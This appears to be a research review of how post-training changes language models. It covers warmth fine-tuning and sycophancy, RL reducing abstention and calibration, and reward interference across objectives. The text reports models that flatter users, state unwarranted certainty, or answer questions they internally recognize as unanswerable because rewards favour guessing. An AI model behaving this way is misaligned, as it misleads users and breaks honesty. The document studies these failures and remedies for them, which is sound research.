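Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL, mainly on a reward for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about six points and most other scores barely changed. The reward did not include a check of facts against a reference answer. This was a single run with no comparison reward, so it is only weak evidence that warmth caused the declines.

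### Why both can be partly right

The total change after warmth training has two parts:

$$\text{warm} - \text{original} = (\text{unaltered} - \text{original}) + (\text{warm} - \text{unaltered})$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning on the conversations regardless of their warmth, and the second is the effect of making them warm. Averaged over the trivia, misconception and medical tests, the three models in Shi and colleagues' study lost 5.9 points. Fine-tuning itself accounts for a loss of 6.3 points and warmth for a gain of 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

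Ibrahim and colleagues measured the total loss of accuracy from warm training, but not how much came from warmth and how much from fine-tuning itself. Their Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points after warm training and 1.2 after cold training. If training on unaltered responses would also have lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, warmth accounts for the other 8.5. If it would have lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, warmth had no effect and the cold style prevented most of the damage. The first reading is more likely for this model, because its mathematics score did not fall and because a warm prompt lowered its accuracy even without training.

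The designs differ in ways that could make either effect easier to see.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | three, all about 8 billion |
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Answers on factual tests | free text | multiple choice or exact match |
| False beliefs about facts | tested | not tested |
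| Control for tone | cold rewrites, on three models | unaltered responses, on all three |

Shi and colleagues trained their models much more heavily, with roughly 500 weight updates against about 200 for the open models in the other study, and twice the learning rate. Heavier training is more likely to cause general damage, which could hide a modest effect of tone. Their tests were also less able to detect that effect. A model that has to pick an option can't soften its answer as the warm models did in conversation. Their sycophancy test used questions of opinion, on which Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, so its score had little room to rise.

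Even so, their prompting experiment supports the view that warmth itself lowers accuracy, because it found losses that fine-tuning can't have caused. They gave the warmth prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues' study to an unmodified Llama-8B, and its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA.

Shi and colleagues showed that a drop in accuracy after warmth training doesn't prove that warmth caused it, since training on the same conversations without the warmth can do as much harm. Ibrahim and colleagues held the conversations and training nearly constant and showed that tone still affects accuracy, at least when warm training is compared with cold. It's quite possible that the drop comes mostly from tone after light training and mostly from forgetting after heavy training.

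One experiment could decide between them. Researchers would take the models from both studies and have a single rewriter produce warm, cold and neutral versions of the same responses, checking that the facts stayed the same. They would train on each version for both the shorter and the longer schedule, repeating each run several times. Then they would ask every question in free text and as multiple choice, with and without the user expressing sadness and a false belief. If the warm models were less accurate than the neutral ones, warmth would be the cause. If warm and neutral models lost the same amount of accuracy while cold ones kept theirs, the original result would be better described as a benefit of coldness. A loss only in free text would suggest a change in the model's disposition rather than its knowledge.

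### Are warmth and rigour opposites?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* placed warmth and rigour at opposite ends of an axis. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude subjective tasks, and Claude labelled each one for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then used a statistical method to find which values tended to appear together. Replies that expressed warmth and encouragement were less likely to express rigour and accuracy, even after the researchers accounted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. The axis is one of four that together capture 15% of the variation.

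This is a pattern across conversations, so it can't show how training a model to be warmer would change it. Positions on the axis are also relative, so a model that began expressing more warmth and exactly as much rigour as before would still move towards the warm end. Expressing rigour is also different from being right, since a reply can give a correct fact without showing any concern for precision, and subjective tasks have no answer key to check against.

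Comparing models doesn't show whether training for warmth makes them less accurate, because the models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations, and Opus 4.6 leaned towards rigour by 0.10. The same models leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian, even though their weights hadn't changed. Anthropic says that a single conversation can express both values and that the causes of these shifts are still unknown.

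Experiments with prompts give better evidence about whether a model can be both warm and accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement, and scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of conversations, while its empathy failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

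A prompt that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth did better on the four models that received it. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%, and neither model became colder than under the ordinary prompt. Both models could therefore be less sycophantic than usual without losing warmth. The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy, so some trade-off remained among the prompts tried. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, and nobody has shown that training can achieve the same result.

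## Does reasoning training weaken instruction following, calibration and abstention?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores a model only on whether its final answer is correct. Users also want a model to follow instructions about how to answer, to sound confident only when it is likely to be right, and to decline to answer when a question has no good answer. A reward that doesn't measure these dispositions may weaken them.

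A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer when none is warranted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. In one example, the user asks for a dog's dose and gives the prescription per kilogram but not the dog's weight, so a good reply asks for the weight.

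### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still have a higher average score than abstaining if the chance were 1%, and claiming to be certain doesn't lower the score.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). Abstaining therefore scores better when *p* is below 50% with a penalty of 1, and below 75% with a penalty of 3.

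Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the model's confidence instead. The model states a confidence *q* with its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between *q* and the outcome *a* (1 if correct, 0 if not):

$$r = a - (q - a)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, its chance of being correct, and this maximum rises with *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its actual chance of being correct. Not every confidence score creates this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would earn −0.31 on average, less than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

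The table shows the average rewards for the 30% example, if abstaining always earns zero.

| Response | Reward for correctness only | Wrong answers cost 1 | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with 90% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| Answer with 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |

The Brier reward still pays slightly for a guess, so it teaches a model to admit doubt but not to abstain.

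Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks create the same incentive to guess. They want developers to change how the leading benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave that incentive in place.

### Abstention before and after training

The cleanest comparison is in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), which tested four models before and after RL training on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On unsolvable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. But the scoring counted only the exact phrase in the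 answer box, so a model that explained in prose that a number was missing got no credit.

Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model judge the whole final answer. They compared two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation of Llama, with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and lower even on mathematics and science. Both models had learned to reason through SFT, so the incentive to guess under RL can't be the only cause.

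The same researchers also tracked abstention through the training of Tülu 3, a model family with published checkpoints. SFT and DPO raised abstention on most kinds of question, and RL with verifiable rewards then lowered it. On questions that lacked essential context, like the dog example, the big drop came earlier, during SFT. The researchers suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions.

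Newer models show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions of six models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. The chat versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. This supports the claim that reasoning training weakens abstention, but it doesn't show by how much. The gap between the two kinds of question would widen even if reasoning training improved answers to answerable questions and left abstention unchanged, and the two versions of a released model may differ in more than reasoning training.

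Reasoning models often notice that a question is unsolvable or missing information and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models typically mention the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues also saw doubts in the reasoning that disappeared from the final answer, and they could raise abstention with a system prompt alone. These results suggest that training changed the models' disposition to abstain more than their capability to recognize unanswerable questions.

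### Calibration before and after training

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs before training, then tested the model on that task and six others.

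| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, the trained task, where accuracy rose by more than confidence, and increased it on the other tasks, where only confidence rose. When a model is overconfident throughout, this error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so these figures imply an average confidence of about 93% for the base model and nearly 100% for the RL model, whatever the task.

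*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. The paper reports that RL makes overconfidence worse, but this depends on how confidence was measured. When it was measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, RL lowered overall calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248 across five mathematics tests but raised a separate measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. When the model stated its confidence, both measures fell. RL seems to make models more certain, but on problems like those in training, the gain in accuracy can outweigh the added certainty.

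SFT may harm calibration less than RL does, unlike in the case of safety. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that, from the same base models, RL improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT produced much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that the base model already gives its final decision a very high probability in almost every response it samples. Since RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces, it has few cautious ones to reward.

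### Instruction following before and after training

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese. They trained four Qwen2.5 base models in several ways. Instruction following declined most clearly in the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model.

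| Qwen2.5-7B | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL alone, with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models lost at most 2.1 points (nine of 420 prompts), which could be chance. All four were base models that already failed on at least 84% of the prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a good chat model would lose.

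The format reward was a small bonus for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, and was unrelated to the user's instructions. The model also learned less mathematics with this reward than without it, so it may have followed instructions better just because training changed it less.

Using a shorter limit on response length during RL can avoid some of the loss. Fu, Gu and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model further RL with different limits. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, its mathematics score rose from 36.1% to 40.0%, and it followed the instructions on only one prompt fewer than before. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 39.8% in mathematics, and its instruction-following score fell from 17.1% to 14.3%.

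### The effect of thinking at answer time

Switching thinking on and off in the same model separates the effect of long reasoning from the effect of training.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared 13 models with and without thinking, using questions about features added to Minecraft after a March 2025 cut-off. Without access to documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models, by 14 points on average, and increased it in none. With documents, the effect varied by model.

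Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the thing in question existed. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3-32B with thinking on replied that the game has no such item, so it gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no grounds for ruling the item out. The result for thinking changes under a more lenient rule that counts such denials as abstentions. Thinking therefore seems to replace admissions of ignorance with unfounded denials more than with invented answers.

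Longer thinking has a less consistent effect. Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1-32B's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy rose, while abstention stayed level on one set of problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The closest evidence on calibration comes from using models as detectors. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models flag unsafe content and hallucinations with and without thinking. Thinking improved overall accuracy, but at low false-positive rates (the share of harmless items flagged), the models caught more real cases without it. Operators need low rates because even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

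This is a problem of ranking rather than calibration, because a strict filter works only if the model's most confident flags are right. The result may arise because thinking pushes nearly every score towards certainty, so the filter can't separate the strongest cases from the rest. Scores based on token probabilities worked much better than the confidence models stated, and combining the two modes recovered the strengths of both.

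Thinking longer can also make a model follow fewer instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues showed this in a small model by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop thinking. When they repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but solved only 63.8% of the problems, down from 70.0%.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in general helpfulness, which declined in reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and partly recovered when the models generated less reasoning or none.

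### What a better reward repairs

If these losses occur because the reward is incomplete, adding what it omits should reverse them. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the results of ordinary RL and RL on this mixture, in percent.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | GSM8K solved | AMC 2023 solved |
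|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Most of the lost abstention therefore came from leaving unanswerable problems out of the training. Including them still lowers accuracy somewhat, but probably by less than the AMC scores suggest. That test has only 40 problems, and the smallest model lost ten points on it while barely learning to abstain. When 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, the same model declined about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its average accuracy.

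The repair trains models to spot faulty questions, but not to admit when they lack an answer. "I don't know" still earns no reward on a solvable problem, however hard, so models still gain by guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions after the repair, but the researchers didn't test any answerable ones, so the model might have been declining nearly everything outside mathematics.

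Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with three different rewards, using data in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Abstention improved by 17.5 points on average. A plain reward for the right response, whether an answer or an abstention, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by two points. A reward that also discouraged reasoning past the first mention of missing information lowered it by three, and a penalty on length lowered it by nine. Under the plain reward, the models still wrote almost as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as before (1,170 tokens compared with 1,261), so a model can reason at length and still abstain.

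The Brier reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 without such analysis. The improvement generalised only partly, as an error of 0.21 remained on unfamiliar tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

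The loss of accuracy can be larger. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, training with the Brier reward gave 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for ordinary RL. This was the largest drop among the five tests, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Average accuracy across all five was 56.5% with the Brier reward and 57.4% with ordinary RL, although ordinary RL reached 60.4% when the model didn't have to state its confidence.

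The paper's own method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It averaged 60.8% accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.128. Merging the two rewards again lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled the error to 0.258. The loss of accuracy thus seems to come mostly from applying one combined reward to every token, a conflict that the next section explains.

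The reward can also include instruction following. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which automatic checks on length, format and keywords improved it. But improving one disposition doesn't protect the others. Tülu 3's RL stage included checkable instructions, and abstention still fell.

Conversely, broader training may weaken reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models. After SFT on long reasoning, RL on 3,995 checkable problems raised the biggest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Another round of SFT then taught the model to answer with or without thinking, and a final round of RL rewarded performance on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following. Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench fell after these last two stages, even though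 the model had generated the reasoning examples for the extra SFT. Alibaba's researchers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the specialised skills. Comparing successive stages can't confirm this, because the later training may have contained too few hard problems.

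## Why can one objective fall when several are trained together?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a single score, so developers who want answers to be accurate, brief and clear have to combine several rewards into one. Training can then raise the combined score while one of those rewards falls.

### Turning several rewards into one score

The most common way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, *s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that the weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another. If accuracy has weight 0.4 and brevity 0.6, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. An all-pass reward prevents this by giving credit only to answers that pass every check. But if none of the sampled answers passes every check,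 they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Multiplying the rewards, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety, is a compromise that still gives partial credit.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average total from the answer's total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

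This procedure discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two answers and two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better answer passes both checks, so the model gets no extra credit for the second pass. The paper's method normalises each reward separately before adding them, which raises the better answer's advantage to 1.41 when it passes both checks.

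GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. This could explain why Ma and colleagues' model lost accuracy when they combined the rewards for correctness and calibration. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, one with 90% confidence and one with 10%. Under the Brier reward, they score −0.81 and −0.01. The second answer scores above the group average, so training reinforces its mistaken reasoning along with its low confidence.

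### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derive a simple rule for whether an objective will rise or fall. They start from the same reweighting as Cho and colleagues' theorem about safety, which here multiplies the probability *p*(*y*) of each answer *y* by *e*<sup>η*s*(*y*)</sup> and rescales the total to one. Here *s*(*y*) is the combined score and η is the size of the step. When η is small, *e*<sup>η*s*</sup> is close to 1 + η*s*, and the total before rescaling is close to 1 + η*s̄*, where *s̄* is the average score. The new probability is therefore

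$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\big]$$

Answers that score above average become more probable and the others less so. To find the effect on one objective, multiply both sides by its reward *r<sub>m</sub>*(*y*) and add up over all answers:

$$\mathbb{E}^{+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

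This objective falls when the answers that do well on it tend to have low combined scores, because the covariance is then negative. If those answers tend to have high combined scores, the covariance is positive and the objective rises. Cho and colleagues' theorem reduces to this law for small steps.

Suppose that a model answers a question in only two ways, and that accuracy has weight 0.4 and brevity 0.6.

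| Answer | Probability | Accuracy | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inaccurate and short | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The average accuracy is 0.7 and the average score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Only the first answer is accurate, so the average of accuracy times score is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The covariance is 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.46 = −0.042, and for a step of size 1 the law predicts that accuracy will fall from 0.700 to 0.658. The exact update gives almost the same result:

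$$\frac{0.7\,e^{0.4}}{0.7\,e^{0.4} + 0.3\,e^{0.6}} \approx 0.656$$

Swapping the weights reverses the effect. The accurate answer then scores 0.6 and the inaccurate one 0.4, the covariance is +0.042, and accuracy rises to about 0.740. With equal weights, the two answers score the same, so nothing changes.

The developer could also keep the original weights but reward brevity only when the answer is accurate. The short wrong answer then scores zero, the covariance becomes +0.084, and accuracy rises to 0.777. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional reward when one objective is much easier than another. They found that training often optimizes the easy reward whatever its weight, so changing the weights alone may not help.

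### Accuracy, brevity and clarity in practice

As the first section described, Lu and Jiang compared ten methods. Five existing methods work on the rewards, four existing methods work on the gradients, and the tenth is their own. They count interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. By this standard, interference reduced accuracy on MATH-500 in 18 of 20 runs on two small Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B.

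Larger models differed in the same way. The accuracy of a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters fell from 74% to 51% as its answers became clearer and shorter, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 31% to 80%.

A fall from a peak could just mean that the training was unstable. To check this, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model was trained for accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it was trained on all three objectives with equal weights. Both runs started at 2%, so joint training still taught the model a lot of mathematics, but about 18 points less than training for accuracy alone. The comparison is a good control because both runs used the same checkpoint, prompts and algorithm.

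Much of the conflict may come from the brevity reward, which an answer earned if it was shorter than the average of all the answers so far. The target therefore kept shrinking as the model's answers got shorter. Trained on brevity alone, the model gave answers of about two tokens and got nothing right. Under joint training, its answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113, compared with 505 when it was trained on accuracy alone. A fixed length limit might have allowed the model to be both brief and accurate.

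The effect also appeared in programming. When a small Qwen2.5 model was trained to write short programs that pass their tests, its programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, but its pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

### Raising the weight of the losing objective

If a low covariance warns that an objective may fall, a training algorithm can respond by giving that objective more weight. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, works like this:

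1. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between each objective's reward and the weight that the current update gives to each answer.
2. It averages these covariances over the batch and keeps a running average across updates.
3. If an objective's running average falls below a chosen target, COVER raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

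On MATH-500, COVER reduced the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. These figures come from the highest target tested. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER kept raising accuracy's weight until it made up 74% of the total instead of a third. The brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lower targets, within the covariance's normal range, made no difference.

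COVER therefore shifted the balance between objectives more than it reduced the trade-off between them, and Lu and Jiang say that it doesn't improve every objective at once. A developer might get a similar result by giving accuracy a large fixed weight. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights on an instruction-following task, using COVER's average weights for the fixed run. COVER followed instructions better (0.714 compared with 0.676) but had a lower helpfulness score (0.729 compared with 0.764).

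COVER also can't reverse a sudden collapse. When a model trained to summarise news articles shortened its summaries to about four tokens, COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, but coverage still fell from about 0.25 to 0.05.

Improving the combined score doesn't guarantee a better model. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the sum for correlations between the rewards. With four rewards, its training reward was 3.9% higher than GDPO's, but its accuracy on unseen problems was about 0.49, compared with 0.52 for both GDPO and plain GRPO. The accuracy figures come from only two runs of each method, though the runs agree closely.

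### Why the law covers only one step

The covariance law does not explain Lu and Jiang's main result. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36, even though its covariance with the combined score was negative for fewer than 1% of training prompts. The law fit the results better on the instruction-following task, where helpfulness fell slightly and its covariance with the combined score was negative for 42% of prompts.

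The law describes a single small step. Each update changes the probabilities of the answers, and with them the covariance, so an objective can fall at first and rise later, or the other way round. Like Cho and colleagues' theorem, the law also treats each prompt separately, so a forecast based on the covariance measured on training prompts can miss damage on other prompts.

Lu and Jiang offer a second theory, about the whole course of training, to explain why some models suffer and others don't. It uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which links the steepness of the slope at any point to the distance still to climb:

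$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

*V* is the model's average combined score, *V*\* is the highest possible score, and ∇*V* is the gradient of *V*. If μ is large, the gradient stays large until *V* is near *V*\*, so training can't stall at a poor solution. If μ is small, training may stall after improving only the easy objectives. In the paper's formula, μ is larger when the model already gives the best answer a high probability and when that answer has a high score. It is smaller when different tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel out.

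We can see why the first factor might matter by adding a third answer to the example that is both accurate and short, and so scores 1.0. In each column below, the inaccurate short answer starts at 30% and the accurate long answer makes up the rest. The figures give accuracy after repeated updates with the original weights.

| Updates | Best answer never occurs | Best answer starts at 0.1% | Best answer starts at 10% |
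|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.681 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 0.240 | 0.332 | 0.949 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

In the last column, the covariance starts negative but becomes positive after two updates, because the best answer is then common enough to outweigh the short wrong one. In the middle column, accuracy falls to a third before it recovers. Real training samples only a few answers to each prompt, so it might never find an answer that rare, and accuracy would keep falling as in the first column. On this account, Qwen3 could combine the three objectives because it already gave some answers that satisfied all of them.

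This is still a hypothesis, because Lu and Jiang couldn't check whether μ is larger for Qwen3. They say the terms in their formula take too much computation for modern models. A high μ also helps only the combined score, and in the two-answer example, a model that is always wrong gets the highest possible score.

### When gradients conflict

Another common explanation concerns the network's weights rather than its answers. Two objectives' gradients conflict when their inner product, and therefore their cosine similarity, is negative. Sun and colleagues' method corrects this conflict.

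Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for accuracy and (−0.6, 0.8) for brevity. Their inner product is −0.6, so a small step for brevity alone would reduce accuracy. But a small step along their sum, (0.4, 0.8), improves both, because its inner product with each gradient is +0.4, though each improves more slowly than it would if trained alone.

Doubling the weight on brevity makes its gradient (−1.2, 1.6). The sum of the two gradients becomes (−0.2, 1.6), and accuracy falls. An objective therefore falls when the part of the other gradient that opposes it is larger than its own gradient, so the outcome depends on the sizes of the gradients as well as the angle between them.

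Gradient projection, which Sun and colleagues used to protect reasoning, removes the part of one objective's gradient that conflicts with another's. *ORPG* (2026) applies it to the lower-priority objective. If accuracy has priority in the example, the projection changes the brevity gradient to (0, 1.6) and the sum to (1, 1.6). Accuracy now improves as fast as it would alone, while the improvement in brevity falls from 2.8 to 1.36 for the same step size.

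Such corrections may add little in practice. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites large studies in which ordinary training did as well as specialised methods once researchers tuned the weight given to each task. The reported gains came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines.

Gradient conflict doesn't explain Lu and Jiang's results either. The cosines between the objectives' gradients mostly stayed at or above zero, even for the models whose accuracy fell. The four methods that combine gradients didn't solve the problem, and with one of them, accuracy fell 42 points from its peak.

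### Several tasks in one run

In Lu and Jiang's experiments, several rewards score the same answer. A developer can also train one model on several tasks, each with its own prompts and reward. Each answer is then scored only by its own task's reward, so training on one task can hurt another only through the weights they share.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, science, logic and programming, either mixed together or in separate stages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

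| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| RL, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

All four scores rose when SFT mixed the tasks, so despite the paper's title, there was no visible conflict in that setting. Conflict appeared only between training stages, which the next section covers. The paper reports an average decline of 23.1% there, but this figure averages relative changes, and most of it comes from logic, which fell from 31% to 9%.

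A stricter test compares the mixed model with specialists, each trained on one task. In a second experiment, the researchers trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on six tests. Mixed SFT raised the average by 4.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the SFT specialists on their own tasks. Mixed RL raised it by 5.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the RL specialists. Joint training therefore reduced the average gain very little, if at all, with either method.

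Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found a clearer loss when they used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, programming, factual questions and creative writing together. The model was worse at mathematics than a specialist, even though the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and factual questions stayed close to zero throughout training. The gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out in the total.

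Their specialists also show how tasks can interfere even when training changes mostly different neurons for each task. Among the tenth of neurons that changed most, any two tasks overlapped by less than 0.19, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Among the tenth most active when the model answered, mathematics and factual questions overlapped by 0.515. A change made for one task can therefore affect neurons that the other relies on.

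Gradients miss a further kind of damage. When a model is already as good at mathematics as training can make it, the gradient for mathematics is zero, so no small step looks harmful. It is like standing at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level but every direction leads uphill. Ding and colleagues split the damage from a change δ in the weights into two parts:

$$\Delta L = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

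Here Δ*L* is the rise in the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), *g* is the gradient of that loss, and κ is the average curvature along the change. When *g* is near zero, Δ*L* depends mostly on the second term, so even a small change does harm if the loss curves sharply upward in that direction.

### Mixing tasks or merging models

A developer can avoid joint training by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each task and then merging the copies. The simplest way to merge them is to add the weight changes from each copy to the original weights.

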